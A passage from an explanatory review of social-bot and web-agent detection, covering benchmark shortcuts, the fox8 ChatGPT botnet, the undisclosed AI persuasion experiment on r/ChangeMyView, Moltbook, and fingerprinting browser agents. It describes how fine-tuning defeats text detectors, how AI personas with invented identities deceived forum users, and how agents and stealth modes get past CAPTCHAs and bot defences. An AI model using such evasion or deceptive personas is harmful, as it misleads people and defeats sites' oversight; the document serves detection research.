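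Hays and colleagues therefore sorted the bots by type and tried to predict which dataset each one came from. Telling two research teams' fake followers apart should be difficult if both teams had collected typical ones, but a decision tree with a single question identified the right dataset for 97% of them. For spammers, from seven datasets, the balanced accuracy was 0.75, compared with about 0.14 for guessing. For people, from six datasets, the balanced accuracy was 0.43, compared with about 0.17 for guessing. Language could help identify a dataset. The Rome bots, for example, had tweeted mostly in Italian.

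Hays and colleagues used these results to develop a two-part test for any dataset. If simple rules can separate its bots from its people, the differences between them in that dataset are simple. If complex models trained on it then fail on other data, bot detection itself is not simple, so the dataset probably reflects how its makers collected and labelled accounts. The test would work as well on the later benchmarks for AI agents that browse the web.

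The second half of the inference is less secure than the first. Two companies that sell fake followers may build them differently, and a decision tree could tell their products apart even if researchers had sampled both perfectly. Cresci and colleagues make a similar point in their 2023 reply, which says that each bot network typically has its own peculiar traits. The result for people is harder to explain this way, but it was also the weakest of the three. The cause makes little difference to anyone who wants to use a detector on new accounts, because the detector fails either way.

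Cresci and colleagues, who included the makers of cresci-2017 and Botometer, had a stake in the dispute. They replied that comparing a tiny decision tree fitted to one dataset with a detector designed for all kinds of bots was unfair. They objected especially to using the verified badge, because researchers had used it to choose and label the accounts.

But the objection about the badge supports the case made by Hays and colleagues, who had not recommended the trees as detectors. TwiBot-20 includes the badge among the 38 profile properties it supplies for each account, so a complex detector can take the same shortcut as the tree, and nobody may notice. The similar scores make it likely that the complex detectors took it, but Hays and colleagues did not look inside them to confirm this.

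Cresci and colleagues also complained that the study condemned the whole field after testing only detectors that learn from labelled examples. Hays and colleagues did not test methods that look for groups of similar accounts, but there is some evidence that these would not have done well on the benchmarks either. When Feng's team ran Cresci's string-of-letters method on all of cresci-2017, it classified only 40% of accounts correctly, while calling every account a bot would have been right more than 70% of the time. However, Cresci had designed the method to examine one suspicious group at a time, not a mixture of unrelated bots.

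The two sides disagreed more deeply about the remedy. Hays and colleagues wanted better data, but Cresci and colleagues doubted that anyone could assemble a representative sample of bots without knowing how many existed and of what kinds. The best-hidden bots are missing from every dataset. Cresci and colleagues still thought detectors had been worth building, because some had led platforms to remove malicious accounts, but they concluded that none of the technical advances so far had substantially improved researchers' ability to detect social bots.

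### What TwiBot-22 repaired

Hays and colleagues did not test TwiBot-22, which has some clear advantages over its predecessors. It is about five times as large as TwiBot-20 and records 14 kinds of relation, including who retweeted, mentioned or replied to whom. About 14% of its accounts are bots, which is much closer to most estimates for Twitter than the 76% in cresci-2017. The crawl started from a single account, a machine-learning conference's, but at each step the researchers chose accounts for variety.

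The labels are its main weakness. Five experts judged each of the 1,000 accounts in the hand-labelled sample. The researchers used 800 of these to train seven classifiers, wrote eight rules based on signs such as spam keywords and verified badges, and combined the results into a label for each of the million accounts. The labels agreed with the experts on 90.5% of the other 200 accounts, but if bots made up 14% of those 200, a program that called every account human would have agreed on 86%.

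Using detectors to label a benchmark for detectors is also circular. Three of the seven classifiers were *graph neural networks*, which judge an account partly by the accounts it is linked to. The three detectors that scored highest on the finished benchmark used the same three designs. They may be the best detectors, or they may have reproduced mistakes in the labels. Graph-based detectors also ranked highest on TwiBot-20, which people labelled, so their advantage is probably at least partly real.

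The highest accuracy on TwiBot-22, 79.7%, can also mislead, because a program that labeled every account human would score higher on a random sample of the dataset. F1 is more informative, and Feng and colleagues report that BotRGCN, the detector with that accuracy, had an F1 of 0.58 on TwiBot-22, down from 0.87 on TwiBot-20. Some of that drop is expected because bots are rarer in TwiBot-22.

TwiBot-22 made it possible to test transfer within one dataset. Feng's team picked out ten communities, trained detectors on one and tested them on another. A graph detector called GAT had beaten an older method, LOBO, by about six points on TwiBot-20 and four on TwiBot-22, but did worse than LOBO on average when it was trained and tested on different communities. This was an easier test than the one Hays and colleagues set, because the same team had collected and labelled all ten communities.

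Researchers have since extended automatic labelling to other platforms. Wan, Luo and colleagues (2024) used it for a dataset of 65,749 bots and 345,886 genuine accounts from the Chinese network Sina Weibo. A dataset that large gives a detector far more examples to learn from, but its size doesn't show whether the labels are correct.

### Twitter closes its data

Hays and colleagues ended their paper, published in spring 2023, by asking platforms to give researchers rich data with reliable labels. Twitter had already announced early that year, a few months after Musk bought the company, that it would end free access to its programming interface, which outsiders had been able to use to request public data since 2006.

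In May, Shannon Jankowski of the writers' organisation PEN America warned in *The Hill* that the new prices were too high for Botometer, Bot Sentinel and Hoaxy, a tool that tracks how claims spread. According to the First Amendment Coalition, she feared that journalists would be less able to fight false claims in the coming presidential election.

Botometer X, which replaced Botometer, looks up precalculated scores instead of fetching an account's tweets on demand. The scores rely on data collected before June 2023, according to the notice on *botometer*, the software page of Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe). Accounts created since then therefore have no score, and an account sold to a spammer since then still has its old score.

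This also made it harder for outsiders to check a detector. Nobody can repeat Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's nightly scoring with an archive of fixed scores. Yang and colleagues recommended scoring accounts promptly and labelling them by hand, and both require recent data.

Researchers had published some older benchmarks only as lists of account numbers, so anyone who wanted to use them had to fetch the profiles and tweets again. Hays and colleagues had already left out two of these because too much time had passed. Without affordable access, other researchers can't easily rebuild such benchmarks even where the accounts still exist.

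In 2026, a researcher studying bots on X (formerly Twitter) can pay for data, use data others have already collected, or look up old Botometer scores. According to its catalogue entry, Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api* also calculates new scores from data the user supplies, so researchers who can get data elsewhere can still use it. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives qualifying researchers a right to request data from the largest platforms to study risks to society in the EU.

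Smaller networks are more open. OSoMe's *Open Source* page lists a program that collects the full public stream of posts from Bluesky, another that searches several Mastodon servers, and a dashboard for the data that TikTok supplies to researchers. A team could build a new benchmark from Bluesky fairly cheaply, but it would need labelled accounts from X to test whether a detector trained on that benchmark also works on X.

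## 2023–2026: social media accounts run by language models

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few months before Twitter ended free access to its data. Anyone could use a language model to write new, grammatical posts at almost no cost. Bots no longer had to repeat messages or fill in templates, and they stopped making the odd mistakes that had exposed some accounts in DARPA's 2015 contest. Fixed posting schedules were already easy to disguise, and they are even less useful for detection when a program replies to other people's posts, because those people largely determine when it posts.

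Fluent text leaves other evidence about an account intact, such as when somebody registered it, which phone number they gave, whose card paid for a verified badge, who follows whom, and whether many accounts log in from one server. An operator can disguise this evidence too, but doing so takes money or effort. Outsiders can see an account's age and connections, and the platform can see the rest.

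Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, compared how well text and account data identify bots among 2,432 labelled Twitter accounts. A random forest that used only account data, such as age and follower counts, reached an AUC of 0.977. One that used only the biography and a single tweet reached 0.830, and one that used both kinds of data reached 0.981. Katyal then edited the bots' tweets to remove surplus links, hashtags, mentions and capital letters, and the text detector's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785. The account-data detector was unaffected because it didn't use the tweets.

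The 0.977 figure is probably too optimistic. In the collection, 46% of the people had a verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots, so a detector could use the same kind of shortcut that Hays and colleagues found in older benchmarks. The bots also probably predate ChatGPT, since Katyal calculated the accounts' ages as of January 2018. Operators can also buy old accounts.

### The fox8 botnet

Early versions of ChatGPT often used the phrase "as an AI language model" when refusing requests. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), Kai-Cheng Yang, who maintains Botometer, and Filippo Menczer searched for that phrase in tweets posted between October 2022 and April 2023. They found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts, but when they checked 100 of the accounts by hand, 76 appeared to belong to people sharing something ChatGPT had written.

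Researchers got their first lead from refusal messages that some accounts had posted. They noticed that several of these accounts kept linking to the same three websites, one of which was fox8.news. They then found the full network by collecting every account that had linked to any of the three, 1,140 in total, and called it fox8.

The accounts had posted 1,205 tweets that revealed the use of a language model. Of these, 81% were refusals to write something harmful, and another 12% were statements that the model couldn't do something, such as browse Twitter. The operator had evidently posted the model's output without checking it. A filter for one phrase would have blocked most of these tweets, so Yang and Menczer thought fox8 was probably "the tip of the iceberg".

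Apart from the slips, the accounts were convincing. They mixed original tweets, replies and retweets, and many posted selfies stolen from other sites. Most were more than seven years old, so a detector that scored older accounts as more likely to be human would have made mistakes. The connections among the accounts were much stranger. Each followed about 13 of the others and was followed by about 14, with little variation, whereas follower counts among real users vary enormously.

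Botometer caught almost none of these language-model accounts with the cutoff at the midpoint of its scale. Its developers had trained the version used before ChatGPT existed, and the accounts looked human on most of the traits it measured.

Yang and Menczer also tried two tools for recognising text written by a language model. GPTZero, a commercial detector, gave scores near zero even to the tweets in which the model identified itself. OpenAI's classifier did better. When they averaged its scores over each account's tweets, the fox8 accounts averaged 57.7 out of 100 and a comparison group of 1,140 people averaged 48.6. The best threshold, 52.7, gave an F1 of 0.84.

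Yang and Menczer then applied that threshold to 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts, and the classifier flagged 815 (41%). They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the classifier gave scores above 60 to "thank you" and "amen". The F1 of 0.84 came from a test set that was half bots, whereas Yang and Menczer believed that bots using language models were still rare on Twitter.

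### Detectors trained on language-model accounts

Researchers have since trained detectors specifically on such accounts. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, combined three kinds of information: the profile, the order in which an account tweeted, replied and retweeted, and scores from two detectors of machine-written text. They tested the system on Yang and Menczer's data, known as fox8-23, and on BotSim-24, a dataset whose bots come from a simulated social network. They also tested it with some of the information removed:

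| Information used | Accuracy on fox8-23 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Order of actions only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| Text-detector scores only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

Using the profile alone worked at least as well as using the full system, so these results provide little evidence about whether the detector can recognise the use of a language model. In fox8-23, the bots' profiles commonly mention cryptocurrency, while the human accounts come from four collections that other researchers had made years earlier. A detector could learn that difference without examining the tweets.

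Wang and colleagues also divided each dataset at random, which put accounts from the same botnet in both the training and the test data. The 98.5% therefore measures how well the system recognises other fox8 accounts, not how well it would perform on another operator's bots or on bots run by a language model absent from the training data.

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, tested detectors on unseen models, though on single posts instead of whole accounts. They generated 505,159 posts on 11 divisive subjects, such as Brexit and abortion, and compared them with tweets that people had written before March 2022. They used four models from OpenAI and Meta, both as supplied and after *fine-tuning* (further training on examples of the desired style). Fine-tuning each model on 800 or 2,000 ordinary tweets took at most three hours and cost between 3 cents and $26.

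The study's best detector was itself a small language model, trained to separate human posts from generated ones. The table shows its accuracy after training on posts from different models, alongside GPTZero's accuracy. The fine-tuned versions are those trained on 2,000 tweets. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model that wrote the posts | Detector trained on the same model | Detector trained on Llama-3-8B | Detector trained on fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | GPTZero |
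|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 97.8% | 75.7% | 94.5% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 71.9% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 49.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 98.1% | 95.9% | 74.5% | 82.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 82.4% | 51.4% | 77.1% | 49.8% |

A detector trained on one ordinary model could recognise posts from another that it had never seen, because ordinary models write in similar ways. GPT-4o, for example, wrote longer tweets than people did and used far more emojis. Fine-tuning removed most of these differences, so the detector lost most of its advantage. A detector trained on a different fine-tuned model kept some accuracy, but both models in this test had been fine-tuned on the same tweets and given the same prompts, and a real operator would keep those tweets and prompts private.

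An account usually has more than one post, and averaging a weak signal over a hundred posts can make it strong, but only if errors about the same person tend to cancel out. In Yang and Menczer's comparison, the average scores of human accounts varied almost four times as much as those of the bots, so some people consistently write in a way that a detector scores as artificial. Dawkins and colleagues recommended combining text with information about the account and its network.

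### What readers notice

People in the same study did little better than chance. Dawkins and colleagues recruited 250 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and asked them to say whether tweets came from a person or an AI. Participants were right 61.2% of the time when the tweets came from ordinary GPT-4o and 53.9% of the time when they came from the fine-tuned version.

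A conversation provides more evidence than a single tweet, but longer conversations are not always easier to judge. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people tried to recognise AI-generated Reddit discussions. Their accuracy improved as the discussions got longer, peaked at eight comments, and then declined. Participants said the AI-generated discussions were too polite and formal, lacked slang and swearing, and avoided taking sides. The researchers had asked the models to behave like Reddit users without giving them individual personas, so an operator who made more effort could probably remove several of these signs.

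People who know one another have an additional advantage in spotting bots. Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting AI Impostors*, had middle school students play a game in which three to five students chatted anonymously with an equal number of bots, each impersonating one of the players. After every 100-second round, the students voted on whom to eliminate. They got better with practice, even though the researchers gave the bots more personal information on the second day. The students mostly judged the wording at first, but later relied more on shared experiences and on things a program without a body couldn't know.

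The study was small, and the students shared a classroom and knew that half of the participants were bots. Reddit users are mostly strangers and don't normally expect half of a discussion to be artificial. Even close friends and relatives failed to identify an AI imitation 44% of the time in an experiment by Shi and colleagues, which Schumacher and colleagues cite.

### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

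Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers who said they were from the University of Zurich tested whether AI-generated comments could change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue against their opinions. They didn't tell the users or the moderators. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the comments, 34 accounts posted more than 1,500 times. The researchers inferred users' gender, age, ethnicity and politics from their posting histories and tailored the replies accordingly.

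The accounts also invented personal histories. One posed as a survivor of sexual assault, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. These accounts were cyborgs, because the researchers reviewed the comments before posting them (Willison, 2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*).

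The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, so it shows that such accounts can take part in a closely moderated forum for four months. It doesn't measure how many readers were suspicious, because nobody asked them. The accounts also did little to attract attention, each posting about one comment every three days on average.

Reddit's automated spam filters may have detected more than its users did. If a copy of 404 Media's story on the forum Administrata is accurate, the filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, meaning that Reddit hid their posts without telling them. It isn't clear which traits triggered the filters, or how many comments other users had read by then.

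After the moderators made the experiment public, Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the researchers' conduct "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers' preliminary paper was taken offline.

### People posing as agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit but intended for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 and gave people a reason to pose as agents. Within days its agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism, and calling for the end of humanity. People widely shared screenshots as evidence of what agents would do when left to themselves.

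The security company Wiz soon found the site's database open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the 1.5 million agents the site claimed belonged to only about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. The number of accounts was therefore almost meaningless as a measure of how many independent participants there were. Moltbook also didn't check whether an agent was really an AI, and a person could post as one by sending the site an ordinary web request. The ratio alone doesn't show who wrote the posts, since one person could own 88 genuine agents.

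Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used timing to try to separate the agents' own activity from their owners'. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post. If the owner tells the agent to post immediately, the rhythm breaks. Li measured how regular the posting was with the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the intervals between posts divided by their mean. An agent that posts at intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has a coefficient of about 0.18. With intervals of 0.5, 1, 12 and 2.5 hours, the mean is still 4 but the coefficient is about 1.17.

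Li used regular timing, an old sign of a bot, to decide which bots were acting without a person. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classified the 15.3% with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a coefficient above 1 as influenced by people. The rest fell in between.

These percentages are uncertain because Li had no accounts whose true status was known. An agent might post irregularly because it posts on only some of its visits. The measure is also sensitive to interruptions. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, except for a single 44-hour gap among 20 intervals, would have a coefficient of about 1.5, well inside the range for human influence, unless the gap was excluded.

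Moltbook closed for about 44 hours after the security breach, and Li used the closure to validate the method. All owners had to reconnect their agents afterwards. Li reports that accounts with irregular timing returned first, making up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours. But Li also writes that agents with regular timing resumed posting before people re-engaged, so the closure provides weak support for the classification.

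Li also traced six of the most famous themes to the first accounts that posted about them, and none of these accounts was clearly autonomous. But only four of them had posted enough to be classified. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four picked at random would include none about half the time. Better evidence comes from Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who, according to Li, traced several of the most popular screenshots to people's marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist.

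Later studies were more cautious about classifying individual accounts. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) covers 61 days and 175,036 agents but could not determine whether any given agent was autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), these categories overlap because even an agent that posts without supervision follows files in which its owner has described its beliefs, personality and posting rules. The same study found that people had bypassed the site's agent verification to run large spam campaigns. Checking that a language model wrote a post would not show whether the idea came from the agent or from a person.

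### Can AI personas escape group detection?

Language models weaken group detection too. An operator can give each of a thousand accounts its own biography, interests and style, and have the model write every post from scratch. Accounts that each decide separately whether to post, reply or retweet will seldom produce the long shared sequences of actions that Cresci's team looked for. Yang and Menczer suspected that the fox8 accounts all chose their actions using the same simple set of probabilities, and expected later bots to make their own decisions.

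However, the accounts still serve one person's purpose and often use the same equipment. The fox8 accounts left traces that did not depend on the wording of their tweets. The three websites they promoted were registered within two days of each other and shared a network address. The accounts also followed, retweeted and answered one another to appear more popular.

On Moltbook, four accounts produced 32% of the comments that Li first collected, almost all of them on one day. Their comments were more varied than those of a typical account, so a search for repeated text would have missed them. But when more than one of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concluded that one person controlled all four, although the variety of the text meant there could have been several operators.

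Both operators were careless, and a better one could add delays or stop the accounts from following each other. These precautions make the accounts less effective, as Chao Yang's team had argued about earlier spammers. Accounts that don't support one another are less visible, and late comments get fewer readers. An operator who sells something must also send buyers somewhere, so a shared destination is especially hard to avoid.

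An operator who only wants to change opinions does not need accounts that share a link or a slogan. The accounts in the Reddit experiment could use a different identity and argument for each reader. A detector that looked for accounts supporting the same side would also flag sincere campaigners. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need the platform's records of registrations, logins and payments.

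## 2023–2026: detecting AI agents that browse the web

An online shop usually has to judge a new visitor by their connection, browser and behaviour on the page, because it lacks the posts, followers and history that a social media platform can study. It may have only a few seconds to decide whether to show a page or accept an order. Security companies had used such evidence against simple bots for years. When web agents appeared in 2023, researchers had to find out whether it would also identify software that can read a page, fill in a form and solve a puzzle.

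### How much traffic is automated?

Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web pages, reported in *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) that more than half of the traffic to sites on its network in September 2026 was automated, and that AI agents were the fastest-growing part of it. Fortune (2026) reported Cloudflare's June figure as 57.5% of webpage requests. Thales, a French technology group, put bots at 53% of traffic in its 2026 report, but thought they had overtaken people in 2023, three years before the date Cloudflare gave. Each company sees only part of the web, and there is no standard way to measure bot traffic.

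These figures cover far more than AI agents. They also include automated traffic from search engines indexing pages, monitoring services checking whether sites are working, and AI companies collecting text to train their models. However, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear explain in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that Cloudflare began blocking AI training crawlers by default on new sites.

Security companies mostly report how fast agent traffic is growing. In its report for the third quarter of 2026, DataDome counted nearly 25 billion agent requests on its network, a rise of 41.5% (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors*). HUMAN Security found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms had grown by nearly 8,000% in a year (The Next Web, *Dead internet theory becomes measurable fact as AI agents flood the web*). Growth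 that fast usually starts from a very small number. Neither company's figure gives agents' share of visits, the base rate a site needs to judge a detector's precision.

### What a website can observe

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) describes the technical evidence in the order a site receives it.

The site first sees the visitor's network address. It can look up whether the address belongs to a data centre, a university or a home internet provider, and whether anyone has reported it for abuse. A *local* agent runs on the user's own computer, so it has the same address as the user. A *cloud* agent runs on its operator's servers, so its address may belong to a data centre. But two of the cloud agents that Fayolle and colleagues tested nearly always used addresses that did not appear to belong to data centres.

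The visitor's software then begins a handshake to set up an encrypted connection. It sends a list of the encryption methods and optional features it supports, which varies between programs. JA4 condenses each list into a short code that sites can compare. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent had a code that no other tool in the study shared. Local agents often had the same code as a person's browser because they used an ordinary copy of Chrome.

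Each page request also carries headers, including one called User-Agent that names the browser and its version. Any program can put any name there, but the header can still be useful when it conflicts with other evidence. Kang and colleagues found that the agent framework AutoGen sent inconsistent information about its browser.

Once the page has loaded, the site can run a script that reads the browser's traits, such as its screen size, fonts, permissions and number of processor cores. In the study by Fayolle and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent always had a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels, and no other visitor did. Another agent, Skyvern, reported 32 processor cores, while the researchers' laptops reported eight.

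The script can also record mouse movements, clicks, scrolling and key presses, along with their timing. This evidence arrives last, and a visitor who reads one page and leaves may provide very little of it.

### Why robots.txt and CAPTCHAs no longer separate people from software

A site can use a file called *robots.txt* to list the pages that automated programs should avoid, but programs can ignore it. Of the 12 tools that Fayolle and colleagues tested, only Scrapy, a program for copying web content, complied with the file. It did so because of its default settings.

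Machine learning had already solved many of the older CAPTCHA puzzles, and some bot operators paid people to solve the rest. Newer CAPTCHAs may show only a checkbox, or nothing at all, and classify visitors by their browser traits and behaviour. They are therefore bot detectors and can make the same mistakes as other detectors. Web agents can also read the instructions on a page and click where directed.

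An agent can also ask its user to solve the puzzle and then carry on alone, so a correct solution proves only that a person was present at that moment.

Some sites use *proof of work* instead, which makes the visitor's computer do a calculation before the page opens. The delay hardly matters to one visitor, but the computing becomes expensive for someone copying millions of pages. Proof of work doesn't distinguish people from agents, because an agent with a full browser can do the calculation too.

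### Nine test sites and six web agents

Fayolle and colleagues tested these defences between January and May 2026. They built nine sites, each with a different defence or combination of defences, and a tenth with none. Most visitors had to fill in a three-field form and submit it with a code the page had just generated, which proved they had seen the live page.

The researchers sent three simple programs that fetch pages, three tools that control a browser with a script, and six web agents to the sites, which they also visited themselves. They collected 1,383 usable visits.

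| Visitor | Where it ran | Defended sites passed, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers | Their laptops | 9 |
| OpenClaw | Local | 9 |
| Claude for Chrome | Local | 7 or 9, depending on the model |
| ChatGPT Agent | Cloud | 7 |
| Browser Use | Local or cloud | 6 or 7 |
| Browser Use in stealth mode | Cloud | 4 |
| Skyvern | Cloud | 6 |
| Crawl4AI | Local | 5 |
| Crawl4AI in two stealth modes | Local | 4 and 6 |
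| Three scripted browser tools | Local | 5 |
| Three simple page fetchers | Local | 1 to 3 |

OpenClaw passed every defence, and so did Claude for Chrome with one of its two models. With the other model, Claude for Chrome found the right place to click on Prosopo's CAPTCHA but failed to click it. That CAPTCHA stopped more agents than any other single defence. Two of the nine sites combined several defences, so an agent that failed Prosopo's CAPTCHA also failed the combination that included it.

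Some of the passes probably had more to do with the network the researchers used than with the tools. Cloudflare's free bot protection let all three page fetchers through, although they were openly identified as automated. The researchers think this happened because their university's network addresses had a good reputation. The same programs might have been blocked if they had run from a data centre.

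Agents that passed a defence still left evidence of what they were. Fayolle and colleagues trained a random forest on 80% of the visits and tested whether it could classify the remaining 20% by tool or as human. They did this ten times, with a different random split each time. They left out the simple page fetchers, which can't run the script that reads browser traits.

| Evidence used | Accuracy |
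|---|---|
| Handshake | 45.4% |
| Network address | 59.6% |
| Network address and handshake | 80.6% |
| Browser traits | 93.1% |
| All three | 99.3% |

Cloud agents were the easiest to recognise because their operators run many copies of the same system. Their network address and handshake were enough to identify every one. Local agents shared the researchers' network and often their browser, so the forest could separate them reliably only when it also had the browser traits.

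Some agents offer stealth modes to avoid detection, but two of the three tested passed fewer defences than the ordinary version of the same agent. The modes changed only some of the browser's traits, and the resulting contradictions made the agents easier to detect.

The 99.3% result for people is less certain than it looks, because all the human visits came from two Linux laptops of the same type. The local agents ran on the same laptops, which made that comparison fairer, since the forest could not use hardware to tell them from people. But the forest was trained on human visits from only those two laptops. A real site also receives people on phones, old computers and unusual browsers, and some of these visitors may share traits with an agent.

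The test visits also came from the same agent versions as the training data. Fayolle and colleagues noticed that several tools changed during the study, which lasted only four months. A site that relied on these fingerprints would have to collect new ones whenever an operator updated its agent.

### Telling one agent from another

Kang and colleagues, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, focused on attribution. They tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as well as three open-source frameworks: AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern. For comparison, they recorded people and three traditional crawlers.

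They designed their pages to expose differences in how agents read. Some agents look at screenshots, while others read the page's code or a text description of its buttons and fields. On one page, a button appeared only when the mouse moved over a panel, but a program that read the code could find it without moving the mouse. Another had a quiz whose buttons had hidden labels that did not match the visible answers. A third delayed confirming a click by 1.5 to 3 seconds to test whether the visitor would wait.

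A decision tree that combined request timing, handshakes, headers and behaviour correctly identified every agent, crawler and person, but it needed time to collect the evidence. After three requests, its F1 was a little above 0.6, and it relied mainly on network evidence because the visitors had not yet done much on the page. Anthropic's and Google's agents looked almost identical at the network level but used the mouse and keyboard differently.

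The three open-source frameworks all used the same language model, GPT-5.4-mini, but the tree could still distinguish them, so the fingerprint must have come from the software around the model. This limits attribution, because anyone can download Browser Use, and a site that detects it still can't identify the company or person running it. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes a similar problem with users, whom a site can't see when an agent acts for them.

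The 100% accuracy also applies only to the visitors in the study. A decision tree assigns every visitor to one of the classes it was trained on, so it would misclassify a new company's agent as one of the six agents, a crawler or a person.

### Adding a class for agents

Many websites already have detectors that separate people from bots. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Technical University of Munich, tested how such detectors classify an AI agent. They trained four detectors on the behaviour of people and bots, then ran the detectors on 1,025 sessions in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, operated a browser.

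| Detector | Agent sessions classified as human |
|---|---|
| MLP, a simple neural network | 39.1% |
| SAINT, a neural network designed for tables of data | 34.5% |
| Random forest | 30.0% |
| XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence | 0% |

The researchers then trained three kinds of model to tell people, bots and agents apart. They ran each model ten times on different samples. In all 30 runs, the F1 score for agents was 1.000, meaning the models found every agent and never mistook a person or a bot for one.

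In a further test, agents used four increasingly realistic methods of imitating human mouse movement to avoid detection. The last method used recorded human movements. The detectors still recognised every session.

Choudhary and colleagues argue that the original detectors failed because they had only two labels for three kinds of visitor. But XGBoost had the same two labels and classified every agent as a bot. They discount this success because XGBoost relied on "coincidental" features, such as missing scroll events and clicks without prior mouse movement, although their own three-class detectors relied on much the same evidence.

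They also acknowledge that a two-class detector would catch agents if its training data included agents labelled as bots. The improvement therefore probably came mainly from training the detectors on examples of agents. A separate label is still useful because it lets a shop admit a customer's agent while blocking other bots.

### What the perfect score measured

The three classes in the Munich study came from very different sources. The human data was a public collection of more than 14,000 sessions in which people solved CAPTCHAs with a mouse, without typing, scrolling or moving between pages. The researchers generated 5,000 synthetic bots by drawing values for each feature from statistical distributions. The agent sessions all came from Claude, which controlled Chrome through the automation tool Playwright while it did ten tasks, such as logging in to a site or reading Wikipedia.

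A detector could use any difference between these sources, even one unrelated to AI. Two features were enough to find every agent, for example the rate of mouse-movement events and the share of clicks that followed a sudden jump of the pointer. Under the two-part test that Hays and colleagues proposed for older benchmarks, such easy separation is a warning, but only a trial on another team's data could show whether the detector fails elsewhere.

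Since the people never typed or scrolled, a detector could have learned that anyone who types is an agent. To check for this, the researchers removed the features most closely tied to the tasks, and the F1 for agents stayed at 1.000.

This check can't replace data from people doing the same tasks as the agents. Someone reading an article on a phone has no mouse, and someone filling in a form with a keyboard may hardly touch one. The detector might mistake both for agents because neither behaves like a person solving a visual puzzle with a mouse.

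Choudhary and colleagues describe the signal as an artefact of browser automation, not evidence that a language model is reasoning. Playwright does not produce the stream of small movements and wheel turns of a physical mouse. The researchers had expected to identify agents by their pauses while the model chose its next action, and they designed four features to measure those pauses. They still detected every agent after removing all four features.

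An ordinary Playwright script would presumably leave the same signal, but the study couldn't test this because its bots were synthetic. The researchers also think agents that control a computer by other means would probably escape their detector. The perfect score therefore applies to only one way of operating a browser.

### From a balanced test to a real website

Agents also made up a far larger share of the test data than they are likely to make up of most websites' visitors. Each test set had about 154 people, 154 bots and 154 agents. The detector that used the two features above found all the agents with a precision of 99.4%. It therefore misidentified about one of the 308 people and bots as an agent, a false positive rate of about 0.3%.

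On a site with a million visits, the same rates would give these results:

| Share of visits by agents | Agents flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% (as in the test) | 333,333 | 2,000 | 99.4% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 2,970 | 77% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,997 | 25% |

If agents made one visit in a thousand, three out of four flagged visitors would be people or other software.

The calculation assumes that the false positive rate would be the same on a real site, which is doubtful given where the human data came from. The rate is also uncertain because it is based on one false alarm in 308, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 1.8%. At 1.8%, precision would be 36% on a site where agents made 1% of visits.

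The models that used all the features never mistook another visitor for an agent, but a test with no errors among 308 visitors can't rule out a false positive rate of about 1%. At that rate, half the visitors flagged on the same site would not be agents.

### Asking visitors to prove that they are agents

Some website operators now want agents to visit but need to keep out scripts that flood their sites with junk. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) suggests that these operators ask visitors for evidence that a language model is taking part, much as they would use a CAPTCHA to get evidence of a person.

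The challenge is a reading test. The site's program chooses a story template, fills it with random names and values, and uses those facts to work out the answer to a question. The visitor receives only the question and the finished story, which is usually about 800 words long. A language model can understand the story, but a simple script has to guess which words matter.

Eight language models together answered 772 of 800 questions correctly, or 96.5%. The weakest model scored 85% and two scored 100%. Two scripts using keywords and fixed patterns scored 21% and 4% on the same questions. The models' median times ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds. Each answer used about 1,650 tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, so each test cost the visitor a small amount.

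A site would have to limit the number of attempts, because a script with a 21% chance of passing each new challenge has about a 69% chance of passing at least one of five. People can also answer the questions, though they would need several minutes to read what a model reads in seconds.

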